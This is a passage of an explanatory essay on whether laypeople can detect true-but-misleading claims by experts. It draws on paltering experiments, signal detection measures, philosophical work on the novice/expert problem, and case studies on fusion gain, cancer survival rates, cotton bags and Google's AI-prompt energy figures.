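# Can Non-Specialists Detect Misleading Framing by Technical Advocates?

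## What is being asked: experts, advocates and true statements that mislead

People without specialist training often have to act on what specialists tell them, and many of those specialists are arguing for something, such as a product or a policy. Some of what they say is entirely true but still leaves the listener with a false belief. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have each studied parts of the question of whether listeners can tell when this happens. An invented case illustrates most of the terms they use.

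A battery maker advertises a new electric-car battery with the line "charges in ten minutes". Its engineers did measure ten minutes, but for charging from 10 to 50 per cent of capacity in a room at 25°C. Lithium-ion batteries charge more slowly as they fill up, and more slowly in the cold. Suppose charging from 50 per cent to full takes another forty minutes, and the advertised ten minutes becomes twenty-five on a freezing morning. A buyer whose car runs 400 kilometres on a full battery relies on the advertisement to plan a long drive around one ten-minute stop, and finds that the stop adds only 160 kilometres of range.

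The buyer is a novice, or layperson: someone who lacks the knowledge to judge a claim in a given field on its technical merits, even if she is an expert in another field, such as cardiology. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, defines experts as people who have far greater abilities or far more evidence than others in a field, and who are therefore much more reliable on its questions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that expertise is distinct from reputation, since the public can mistake a non-expert for an expert. A technical advocate is a person with expert knowledge who argues for a product, policy or conclusion. The company's spokesman is one if he has expert knowledge of batteries, and so is a hydrologist who campaigns against a dam. Advocacy is not in itself a fault, and much accurate technical information reaches the public through it.

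The advertisement is misleading framing because every statement in it is true, yet it leads a normal audience to a false conclusion. The company reported the charging speed over the battery's best stretch and left out the time to full and the performance in the cold. That makes the ten-minute figure a selective metric, a measure that someone reports because it favours their case while omitting other relevant measures. The company also made a boundary choice, a decision about what to include in a figure, by counting only charging from 10 to 50 per cent in warm rooms. Real advocates have done both in disputes with much higher stakes.

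### Lies, mistakes and simplifications

Nobody can refute the company's claim that its battery "charges in ten minutes" with a stopwatch, because "charges" doesn't specify how full the battery gets. If the company had promised a full charge in ten minutes, knowing that the battery needs fifty, it would have lied. If a technician had misread the log and written "ten" instead of "fourteen", the company would have made an honest error. In both cases the claim would be false, and anyone with the battery and a stopwatch could show it.

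Simplification is harder to separate from misleading framing, because every short statement about a battery leaves something out. A salesman who says "about an hour to fill it" without mentioning temperature has simplified, but on most days his customer ends up roughly right. The difference depends on what a normal audience comes to believe and whether the missing detail would change its mind. It is therefore a matter of degree and varies with the audience. Battery engineers told that a battery charges in "ten minutes" would ask which charge levels that covers, and would not be misled.

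The definition does not depend on intent. The engineers may have written "10–50%, 25°C" in a report for colleagues who all knew why it mattered, and a copywriter may then have trimmed the line to fit a poster without knowing that the cut changed its meaning. The buyer is just as wrong about her journey as if the omission had been deliberate. A novice who looks for signs of dishonesty in such a speaker will find none, because the speaker is not being dishonest.

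### Paltering

Psychologists use the term paltering for deliberately misleading someone with true statements. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish it from lying by commission, which means saying something false, and lying by omission, which means staying silent while the other person believes something false. In one of their examples, a buyer asks whether a used car that twice failed to start in the past year has ever had problems. Answering "never" would be a lie by commission. The seller palters if he replies that the car drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

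In the study closest to the battery buyer's position, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial building than for housing. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, but not that it had commercial plans for this site. Prompted by the researchers, they asked the buyer directly about such plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered by saying that they had only ever developed residential property. Afterwards, 92 per cent of the students who heard the truth believed that the plan was commercial, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the palter and 3 per cent of those who heard the lie. The difference between the last two figures was well within chance. On average, the students would accept $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and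 $45.2 million after the lie. Until the researchers revealed the plan, students trusted the paltering buyer as much as other students trusted the honest one.

Asking directly is the standard protection against people who mislead by silence. In this experiment, the students selling land asked, and the buyer replied with a true statement that they mistook for an answer. They had only a few dollars at stake and no way to check anything, so the experiment mainly shows how well listeners do when they have only the speaker's words to go on. People do much better when they are told the hidden fact. In a pilot study, 100 online participants read definitions of the three kinds of deception and then sorted nine examples. They got 7.9 right on average and were as accurate on palters as on lies. People understand the concept easily, but the students didn't know the fact that the buyer withheld.

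People who palter judge it less harshly than the people they mislead. They can tell themselves that they spoke the truth, but their targets care about having been misled. Rogers and colleagues asked some participants to imagine being a car seller who had paltered and others to imagine being the buyer who later found out. On a seven-point scale of how ethical the seller had been, the sellers gave themselves 3.4 and the buyers gave them 2.5. In another study, participants who imagined discovering a palter rated it about as unethical as an outright lie.

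In another experiment, 98 pairs bargained over land by online chat. The researchers instructed 51 of the buyers to answer honestly and directly, but 10 of them paltered anyway. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people may see paltering as close to honesty. Temptation would also explain the result, because buyers earned a bonus for every million dollars they saved.

The same paper reports a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, in which 52 per cent said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. While 32 per cent considered their palters honest, only 5 per cent thought so of their outright lies. These percentages call for caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard after allegations that she had fabricated data, as Poets&Quants reported in *Harvard Strips Tenure From HBS Superstar Prof Francesca Gino* (2025). On Many Co-Authors'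 data-provenance page *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors state that she helped collect the data for the executive survey but not for the paper's other studies; the fourth did not know. The experiments therefore deserve more weight than the survey.

### Two ways to judge a claim

A buyer who wonders whether "charges in ten minutes" is a fair description can assess the claim directly, by examining the evidence and argument for it, or indirectly, by looking for signs of how reliable the speaker is, such as a track record, a financial interest, or agreement from other experts. Goldman asked whether novices can reach justified judgments about rival experts while remaining novices. Philosophers now call this the novice/expert problem.

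Levy thinks the direct route, settling a technical question oneself, is extremely unpromising. Experts' advantage comes from training and evidence that novices lack, so a novice would have to acquire much of their expertise. Levy allows that choosing between two competing answers may take less skill than working out an answer from scratch, because a novice can build on whatever the rivals agree about. The battery buyer can't do this because only one party is talking to her.

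To audit the advertisement fully enough to learn whether it misleads, she would first have to learn that charging speed changes as a battery fills, or she would have no reason to ask about the starting and finishing points. Next she would need the test record, with the temperature, the charger's power and the age of the cells. The hard part is knowing what a fair account would have included, such as the time to full, the time in winter and perhaps the capacity the battery loses after several hundred fast charges. Finally, she would have to find those figures for this battery and its competitors. Some of this needs no chemistry. Anyone could ask what charge levels the test started and finished at, if it occurred to them that the battery might not have been charged from empty to full.

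Indirect assessment doesn't require her to understand the chemistry, but it doesn't fit this problem well. Most signs of reliability bear on whether a speaker says true things, and the battery maker does, so its record could be spotless. It clearly has an interest in the sale, but so do battery makers that advertise fairly. In *Experts*, Grundmann lists cherry-picking of favourable evidence among the warning signs that laypeople might observe in a supposed expert. But to observe it, they need some idea of the evidence the speaker left out, which requires direct assessment unless somebody else points it out. They also can't rely on how convincing a claim sounds. Grundmann argues that this does not track the truth, because laypeople often find true theories completely counterintuitive and false ones plausible.

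### Measuring detection

A reader who distrusts everything catches every misleading claim, so researchers also have to ask how many fair claims a reader judges misleading.

Two hypothetical readers each judge the same 100 misleading claims and 100 fair ones, flagging those they think are misleading. Reader A flags 60 of the misleading claims and 20 of the fair ones, while Reader B flags 90 and 50. A reader's hit rate is the share of misleading claims they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of fair claims they flag.

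| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| Gap between the two | 40 points | 40 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.3 | −0.6 |

B catches 50% more misleading claims than A, but the gap is 40 points for both. The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. The theory assumes that each claim seems more or less fishy to the reader, and that misleading claims seem fishier on average than fair ones, with a lot of overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures discernment, the ability to tell misleading claims from fair ones. Response bias, written c, is a measure of how fishy a claim has to seem before the reader flags it. A positive value means the reader is slow to flag claims, and a negative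 value means she is quick to flag them, or generally suspicious.

On this model, B is slightly better than A at telling misleading claims from fair ones, and much more suspicious. If A kept the same skill but flagged claims freely enough to wrongly flag 50 fair ones, as B does, she would catch about 86 of the misleading ones. So about 26 of B's 30 extra catches come from suspicion and about four from skill. Whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common misleading claims are. If only 100 of every 1,000 claims mislead, A correctly flags 60 claims and wrongly flags 180, while B correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 450.

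Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, describe a case in which people were more cautious but less discerning. American Democrats and Republicans judged quite accurately whether political items were true. When asked which items they would share, they were much more reluctant to accept any item, and no better than chance at favouring true items over false ones. People also set a lower bar for claims that suit their own views. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this tendency as a third factor alongside sensitivity and the overall threshold.

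A researcher who tests people only on misleading claims cannot tell discernment from suspicion, so the test must include fair claims too. Even then, subtracting the average rating for one kind of claim from the average for the other can mislead, because people use rating scales differently. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) illustrate this in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* with Higham's experience of marking essays. When he moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70 per cent, to Britain, where it was nearer 62, he had to mark his first batch again, although his opinion of the essays had not changed. They then modelled raters with identical discernment who used a seven-point scale in different ways. The difference between the average ratings for true and false items ranged from 1.0 to 2.2, depending only on whether the raters spread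 their answers out or kept to the ends of the scale. They recommend using the area under the curve instead, which depends on how well the ratings separate true items from false ones and hardly at all on which numbers people prefer.

Researchers have applied these ideas mostly to news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations, a large effect, and their errors leaned slightly towards doubting true news. But nearly all the false headlines had failed a fact-check, and the battery advertisement's "charges in ten minutes" would pass one. Three of the pooled papers, with 10,170 American participants, used headlines as they appeared in news outlets. Those participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned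 towards believing too much. Misleading claims that contain nothing false are presumably even harder to detect.

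## Documented cases of selective metrics and boundary choices

Disputes over fusion power, cancer screening, shopping bags and AI chatbots have involved figures much like the battery maker's ten minutes. Each figure was accurate for what was measured, but a different measure or boundary gives a very different picture. Some of the figures came from organizations with something to promote, including a charity and a technology company. Others came from university researchers with no apparent stake in the result.

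### Fusion energy gain

On 5 December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, whose heated walls gave off X-rays that crushed a capsule of hydrogen fuel until some of its nuclei fused. The beams delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) and the fusion released 3.15 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025), which runs the facility, calls this its first "positive-gain ignition shot" and writes that ignition has brought fusion energy "closer to reality than ever before". Gizmodo's *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough* described NIF as the only fusion experiment that "gives back more energy than it takes in".

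Gain is energy out divided by energy in, so it depends on which inputs are counted. Physicists at NIF use target gain, which counts only the laser light that reaches the target. The 2022 shot delivered 2.05 MJ to the target and produced 3.15 MJ, a target gain of about 1.5. The American Physical Society's press release *Lighting a Star on Earth—Again and Again* (2025) describes the input as "the energy used to initiate the reaction", which a layperson could easily take to include the electricity that ran the laser. The laser used about 300 MJ of electricity, as the laboratory's leaders told reporters when they announced the 2022 result.

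The record has since risen to 8.6 MJ, which the National Ignition Facility produced from 2.08 MJ of laser light on 7 April 2025, according to *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). That was still the record in March 2026 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). By then, damage to the laser's optics had forced the facility to limit the laser's energy temporarily, its director reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026).

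| What the gain compares | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy with laser light on the target | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Fusion energy with electricity from the grid | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Electricity a power station could make from the fusion heat, with electricity from the grid | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The last row assumes that a power station turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity. A laser fusion plant can then cover its own consumption only if the target gain multiplied by the laser's efficiency and by 0.4 exceeds one. NIF's laser turns about 0.7 per cent of its electricity into light, so it would need a target gain of about 360. A laser that is 10 per cent efficient would need a gain of 25.

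Notebookcheck, a technology site, called the record shots "still energy-negative". In the laboratory's defense, engineers designed the laser in the 1990s without intending to sell electricity, and newer lasers waste much less energy. Target gain is also the right measure of how well a capsule burns, which is what the experimenters wanted to know. Much of NIF's work serves the nuclear arsenal, and NNSA (2026), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, justified its latest laser upgrade on those grounds. But the laboratory also linked the result to fusion energy, for which the grid figure matters more.

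Physicists had used an even narrower boundary before. In 2014 Omar Hurricane and colleagues at the same laboratory reported in *Nature* a "fuel gain" above one, meaning that fusion had released more energy than the fuel had absorbed. The best shot produced about 17 kilojoules, less than 1 per cent of the 1.9 megajoules in the laser beams, which is a target gain below 0.01.

ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, will use magnets to hold a hot gas, or plasma, in place while heating systems keep it hot. Its designers plan for 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a tenfold gain that physicists write as Q = 10. The 50 MW includes only the heating that goes into the plasma, not the losses in the heating systems or the electricity for refrigeration, pumps and everything else on the site.

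Steven Krivit, a journalist who runs the website *New Energy Times*, objected in 2017 that politicians and reporters had taken ITER's tenfold gain to apply to the whole plant. He put the plant's electricity use during a fusion pulse at about 300 MW. If ITER turned its 500 MW of heat into electricity at 40 per cent efficiency, it would make 200 MW, two-thirds of what it used. On its website, the project now describes the gain as being across the plasma and adds that ITER will not generate electricity.

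A novice could notice either gap without knowing nuclear physics, but she had to suspect that "energy in" was measured partway through the machine and know that lasers and heating systems waste much of the electricity they draw. She would also need to know that ITER's figure of ten and NIF's figure of four aren't directly comparable, because ITER's input is energy delivered to the plasma while NIF's includes laser energy that never reaches the fuel.

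### Cancer survival and cancer deaths

In 2011 Susan G. Komen, an American breast cancer charity, ran an advertisement urging women to have mammograms. It gave the five-year survival rate for breast cancer as 98 per cent when doctors catch it early and 23 per cent when they don't. Both numbers were correct, but readers could infer almost nothing from the difference about how many lives mammograms save.

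The five-year survival rate for a cancer is the share of diagnosed patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. The mortality rate is the share of the whole population who die of that cancer in a given period. Screening can raise the survival rate without preventing any deaths because it changes whom doctors diagnose and when.

If a group of people will all die of the same cancer at 70 and are diagnosed at 67, when they notice symptoms, their five-year survival is 0 per cent. If screening finds the same cancers at 60, their five-year survival is 100 per cent, even though they all still die at 70. Screening has only given them seven more years of knowing that they have cancer. Epidemiologists call those seven years lead time, and the resulting distortion of survival rates lead-time bias.

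Screening also finds tumours that grow too slowly ever to cause harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 40 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40 per cent. If screening adds 100 people with harmless tumours, 140 of 200 patients are alive after five years and the rate rises to 70 per cent, even though 60 people still die.

In 2007, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared prostate cancer statistics in the United States and Britain. Five-year survival was 98 per cent in the United States and 71 per cent in Britain, yet about 26 of every 100,000 American men died of the disease each year, compared with 27 in Britain. American doctors tested far more men without symptoms, so they found more tumours and found them earlier. In 2000, Gilbert Welch, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin found zero correlation between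 changes in five-year survival and changes in mortality for the 20 most common solid tumours in the United States between 1950 and 1995.

In the *BMJ* in 2012, Woloshin and Schwartz criticised Komen's advertisement. They calculated that regular mammograms reduce the chance that a woman in her fifties will die from breast cancer over ten years from 0.53 to 0.46 per cent. That is about seven fewer deaths for every 10,000 women, a real benefit but a much smaller one than the advertisement's comparison of 98 with 23 per cent suggests. Komen replied that mammography was imperfect but the best widely available way of finding the disease.

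The charity could also have defended the statistic. Five-year survival answers a reasonable question from a newly diagnosed patient, and researchers can use it to compare treatments when they randomly assign patients at the same point in their illness. It misleads when used to compare people diagnosed at different times or in different ways. To see this, a novice would have had to realise that the five years are counted from diagnosis and that screening leads to earlier diagnosis. She would then have had to ask for deaths among screened and unscreened women, preferably from a randomised trial, and the advertisement gave no hint that such figures existed.

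### Cotton bags and plastic bags

In *Life Cycle Assessment of grocery carrier bags*, published by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency in 2018, Bisinella, Albizzati and colleagues calculated that a shopper must reuse a conventional cotton bag 7,100 times, and an organic one 20,000 times, to match an ordinary plastic bag on every environmental indicator. At one shopping trip a week, 7,100 reuses would take about 137 years.

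A life cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. To compare products fairly, researchers choose a functional unit, which is the job each product has to do. They also choose a system boundary, which sets the stages and effects they count. Bisinella and colleagues defined the job as carrying one load of shopping, 22 litres in volume and 12 kilograms in weight, from a Danish supermarket to a home. They counted production, packaging, transport, use and waste treatment, but left out litter, which they considered negligible in Denmark.

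The reference was a plastic bag used once for shopping and once as a bin liner, then incinerated. For each indicator, the number of reuses needed is the alternative bag's impact minus the plastic bag's, divided by the plastic bag's. A bag with 53 times the plastic bag's impact would need 52 reuses after its first trip.

| Reuses needed to match the plastic bag | Climate change alone | Worst of all indicators | Worst indicator, leaving out ozone |
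|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cotton | 52 | 7,100 | 1,400 |
| Organic cotton, counted as two bags | 149 | 20,000 | 3,800 |
| Organic cotton, counted as 1.1 bags | 83 | 10,000 | not given |

"All indicators" meant the worst of fifteen indicators, which for cotton was damage to the ozone layer. Organic cotton's figures doubled because the only organic bag the researchers found held 20 litres, less than the 22-litre functional unit, so they assumed that a shopper would buy two. In their sensitivity analysis, counting 1.1 bags instead nearly halved the result. On climate change alone, a weekly shopper with a conventional cotton bag breaks even in about a year.

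The figures lost their qualifications as they spread. State of Green's *Plastic bags are more environmentally friendly* has a heading stating that cotton "needs to be recycled 7100 times", which confuses reuse with recycling. Lifehacker Australia corrected the *New York Times* for writing that an organic tote needs 20,000 uses to offset "its overall impact of production". Bisinella and colleagues had put the point about ozone in a footnote to their summary.

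An Italian bioplastics trade body, whose members sell biodegradable bags, complained in Renewable Carbon's *Assobioplastiche* that these bags had matched or beaten plastic on two key indicators. Other critics focused on litter. A review of seven bag studies by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, found that single-use plastic bags do well on climate and badly on litter, so the ranking depends on which the reader cares about. In an article carried by TechYes, Anders Damgaard, who co-wrote the Danish study, answered that its impact categories followed European Union guidelines. This explains the choice but does not show that litter is unimportant. Climate and plastic pollution also conflict in other assessments. In University of Montpellier's *Plastic pollution*, a reusable plastic crate saves 280 grams of carbon dioxide compared with a single-use wooden one but sheds 21 grams more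 plastic.

The most technical criticism came from Hann (2020), in *Plastics*, a report for the campaign Break Free From Plastic. Hann argued that the researchers had used old data for cotton. With newer data, cotton's ozone damage is 16 times lower, which reduces the number of reuses needed from 7,100 to 446. He then compared each bag's effects with those of an average European over a year. It would take more than 34,000 cotton bags to equal one person's annual ozone damage but only 2,300 to equal their climate impact. He concluded that 31 reuses would be enough.

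The step from 446 to 31 is invalid because expressing both bags' ozone damage as a share of an average person's divides both by the same number. Cotton still does as much ozone damage as 447 plastic bags. Hann's comparison is a good reason to care less about ozone, but 31 is not a break-even point, and it is lower than the 52 reuses needed for climate alone in the Danish study. A novice who relied on Hann for a corrected figure would have replaced one misleading number with another, from an author whose client campaigns against single-use plastic.

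### Energy and water for an AI prompt

In August 2025 Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water. News outlets such as Axios, in *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025), repeated the company's comparisons to less than nine seconds of television and about five drops of water. The television comparison is correct for a 100-watt set, which uses 0.25 Wh in nine seconds.

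Google's researchers chose a wider boundary for energy use than they had to. Counting only the AI chips in the company's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. They added ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for rises in demand, and cooling and power losses. They also listed what they excluded, including model training, users' devices and the external network. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called the result the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt without explaining what it covered.

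The water figure has a narrower boundary than the carbon figure. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the computers' electricity use by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the rate at which water evaporates at Google's data centres. They counted carbon emissions from the power stations supplying the electricity but left out the water that evaporates there, and they did not list this omission among their exclusions.

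Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, told The Verge that Google was "hiding the critical information". Ren and his co-authors had earlier estimated that US power stations consume an average of about 3.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 0.24 Wh adds about 0.75 millilitres, which brings the total to about 1 millilitre, or 20 drops. Google's figure leaves out the power stations' water and is therefore about a quarter of the total, although 20 drops is still very little water.

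Elsworth and colleagues described Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50. The upper estimate came from a paper by Ren and his co-authors, which included water used by power stations. In the paper's American average for the older model GPT-3, a response took about 17 millilitres, of which only 2.2 evaporated at the data centre. Comparing Google's cooling water with the paper's total made the gap look far larger than a like-for-like comparison would.

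Critics also objected to the median. Elsworth and colleagues explained that a few very demanding prompts pull up the average, so the median describes a typical user better. That is a fair reason, but a median can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to give a total. If 90 of 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and ten use 5 Wh each, multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by 100 gives 24 Wh, while the real total is about 72 Wh. Google's method adds a complication, because its researchers worked out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They published neither the average across all prompts nor the length of a typical one.

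Google's carbon figure also depends on an accounting choice. Its researchers used 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a figure reduced to account for the clean energy the company buys. The grids that serve its data centres averaged 345 grams. If the grid average is used instead, and Google's 0.01 grams for making and running the hardware is kept, the total rises from 0.03 to about 0.09 grams per prompt.

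Masley's *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* argued that the Verge's headline was itself misleading because it would reinforce the false belief that chatbots add noticeably to a person's water use. Ren was right that the figure left out most of the water, but Masley was also right that the amount is tiny either way. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* described Ren as "one of the authors named in the study". He had co-written a paper that Google cited, but readers could easily have mistaken him for a Google researcher criticizing his employer.

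To notice any of this, a novice would have had to know that power stations consume water, that companies can count carbon in two ways, and that a total can't be calculated from a median. She would also have had to check the date of the figures. Elsworth and colleagues reported that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies that it was about 8 Wh a year earlier. At that rate of change, a published figure soon becomes a poor guide to current models.

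### What makes such claims hard to audit

These claims are hard for non-specialists to check because the alternative metrics and boundaries are not shown, each choice is defensible on its own, identifying the right comparison takes field knowledge, and the correction is longer than the claim. The cases support some of these reasons better than others.

Alternative figures are mostly missing from short versions. Komen's advertisement had no mortality figure, and a headline about energy gain would not include the 300 MJ. A determined novice could have found much of what she needed in the longer documents. Bisinella and colleagues printed the climate-only results in the same table as the alarming ones, and Google's researchers published the 345 grams that a reader needs to recalculate the carbon. Google's water figure is the exception, because the researchers neither counted water at power stations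 nor listed it as excluded. A list of exclusions can even mislead readers by suggesting that it is complete.

Almost every choice was defensible on its own, so an auditor who challenges them one at a time will get a reasonable answer each time. Target gain suits capsule physics, five-year survival suits prognosis, and rounding up to whole bags reflects what shoppers can buy. Together, such choices can still distort a result, as they did for organic cotton, where rounding doubled a figure that already rested on the worst indicator and old data. Checking which way each choice moves the result helps. Google's median, carbon accounting and water boundary all made its figures smaller, while its broad energy boundary made them larger. The choices in the Danish study also went both ways. The researchers modelled the bin liner with data that reduced plastic's advantage, for instance, and warned that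 reusing the plastic bag for shopping would raise the cotton bag's target. That mixture is evidence against bias, but readers can recognise it only if they can tell how each choice affects the result.

Audits vary widely in how much field knowledge they require. A novice could have asked the fusion scientists how much electricity the laser drew and understood the answer. Lead time takes a paragraph to explain to a newcomer, though many doctors misread survival rates too. The cotton figures are much harder to check, because finding out that the ozone data were out of date requires knowledge of the industrial databases behind the study. Hann, who works with such databases, writes that the difficulty is a lack of that knowledge and of time to check assumptions. His own figure of 31 shows that expertise doesn't guarantee a sound correction.

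A correction can be as short as the claim it corrects, as with "The laser used 300 megajoules of electricity" or "26 deaths per 100,000 in America and 27 in Britain". Explaining why the corrected figure is the one to use takes much longer. Lifehacker Australia needed several paragraphs to correct the single number 20,000, covering the size of the bag, the ozone indicator and the meaning of a reuse. A reader who sees the British and American death rates beside the survival rates, but has never heard of lead time, has no reason to prefer one pair of numbers to the other.

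## Philosophical arguments on whether a novice can choose between experts

A reader who has never heard of lead time could ask an epidemiologist, and any epidemiologist could quickly tell her which pair of cancer figures to use. But she has to decide whom to ask and whether to believe the answer, and a screening clinic may tell her something else. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether a novice can make that choice for good reasons. They have mostly considered choices between an honest expert and a fraud, or between mainstream scientists and dissenters. An expert who says only true things poses a different risk, because he can still mislead her by choosing which ones to say.

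### Trusting without the expert's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a layperson can have good reason for a belief without having any of the evidence for it. His examples include his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. If a scientist has good evidence that smoking causes cancer, and a layperson has good reason to think the scientist has done the necessary research, then the layperson also has good reason to believe it, even if she couldn't follow the studies.

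Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Collecting the data took about 50 person-years, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of it. In 1991 Hardwig went further, concluding that "those who do not trust cannot know" (quoted in Avitabile and Demichelis, 2024, *Expanding epistemic public trust*).

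Hardwig argues that a patient may raise objections with her doctor, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether they are any good. She may therefore have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good to her. He thinks she should not read up on her illness and then make her own diagnosis. She can reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks such charges matter more when a layperson makes them than when a colleague does, because a colleague can test the argument itself. If the experts are divided, she must suspend judgement or admit that she is choosing on some basis other than reason.

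This account covers whether an expert's statements are true, but a misled listener has usually judged that correctly. The battery buyer has good reason to think the engineer did measure ten minutes. She is still wrong about her journey because she drew a conclusion that he never stated and has no evidence for. She would also need a reason to think he had told her what mattered for a long drive.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

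Goldman agrees that novices rarely share an expert's reasons but denies that their trust has to be blind. He imagines a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help her choose between them.

A novice can listen to how two experts argue. Much of what they say will be esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether it is true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and polish, because lawyers can coach a witness to show both.

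A novice can count how many other experts agree with each side. She can also look for appraisals by what Goldman calls meta-experts, people in a position to assess the experts. Degrees and professional licences count as such appraisals, since a university that awards a doctorate is vouching for the holder.

A novice can ask what each expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the papers sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't show that anyone reported a falsehood, because companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well, or left disappointing results unpublished. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for funds may get used to overstating their evidence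 to outsiders, and a novice who consults several of them would hear the same overstatement each time.

Finally, she can look at track records, which Goldman thinks may be her best evidence.

### How much agreement is worth

Goldman shows that agreement among many experts may give a novice no more evidence than one expert's opinion. Another expert's agreement should raise the novice's confidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

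Suppose the novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and knows that experts in the field endorse 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. An expert is then four times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, so one endorsement should raise her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. How much a second endorsement should add depends on how the second expert reached that judgement.

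| How the second expert decides | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Novice's confidence after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the evidence independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Copies the first expert half the time | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Always copies the first expert | 100% | 100% | 80% |

An expert who always copies a colleague gives the novice no evidence beyond the colleague's opinion. The same is true of an expert who agrees with a colleague 40 per cent of the time, if that rate is the same whether the colleague is right or wrong. Counting the experts on each side can therefore mislead the novice. If a guru and nineteen devoted followers endorse a claim while three independent experts reject it, the novice's confidence in the claim should fall to about 6 per cent.

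Experts can talk to each other and still be independent. Goldman allows that an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, tries hard to refute them and fails has given the novice extra evidence. But he rejects the suggestion that novices may assume independence until they learn otherwise, because people in one field often take their views from the same third party.

### Schooling and a search engine

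Citizens vote on policies that depend on science, and in 2011 the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that anyone with a high-school education and internet access can tell which scientists to trust. She ranked people by expertise, from those with a first degree in the subject, through those with doctorates and active researchers, to winners of major grants and awards. Levy reports that she thought "a simple Google search" would turn up most of this information. She said citizens should then check how far the experts agree, whether they are honest and whether they respond to criticism. She counted picking out favourable data and misrepresenting opponents as marks against an expert's honesty. She thought citizens go wrong mostly because something discourages them from using these criteria, and her remedies included more discussion across party lines.

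Johnny Brennan replied in 2020 that the people who most need these criteria are the least likely to use them well. Novices who already hold a wrong opinion lack some of the knowledge needed to apply the criteria, and they resist correction. One of his examples is William Happer, a distinguished physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Brennan considers him an outsider to climate science but asks how a novice would know that. Levy thinks Happer is harder to classify than Brennan allows, because climate science employs many physicists. Brennan proposed that novices assess their own competence and bias as they would an expert's, but a biased novice would have to rely on her biased judgement to do so.

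The debate continued in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal. Jamie Watson compared the novice to the crew in Lewis Carroll's "The Hunting of the Snark", who use a map that shows only sea to search for a creature that may not exist. Martin Hinton had more faith in teaching people to reason about experts. Brennan conceded that they were right to temper his optimism further, and Watson then suggested that novices identify experts through what he called epistemic teams.

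### Levy's case that the criteria only extend trust

Levy accepts that the marks on these lists do distinguish reliable experts from unreliable ones. His objection concerns who can read them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A novice needs the criteria most when she doesn't know whom to trust, or already trusts the wrong people.
2. They can help her then only if she can apply them reliably.
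3. To apply any of them reliably in a live dispute, she would need to know the field.
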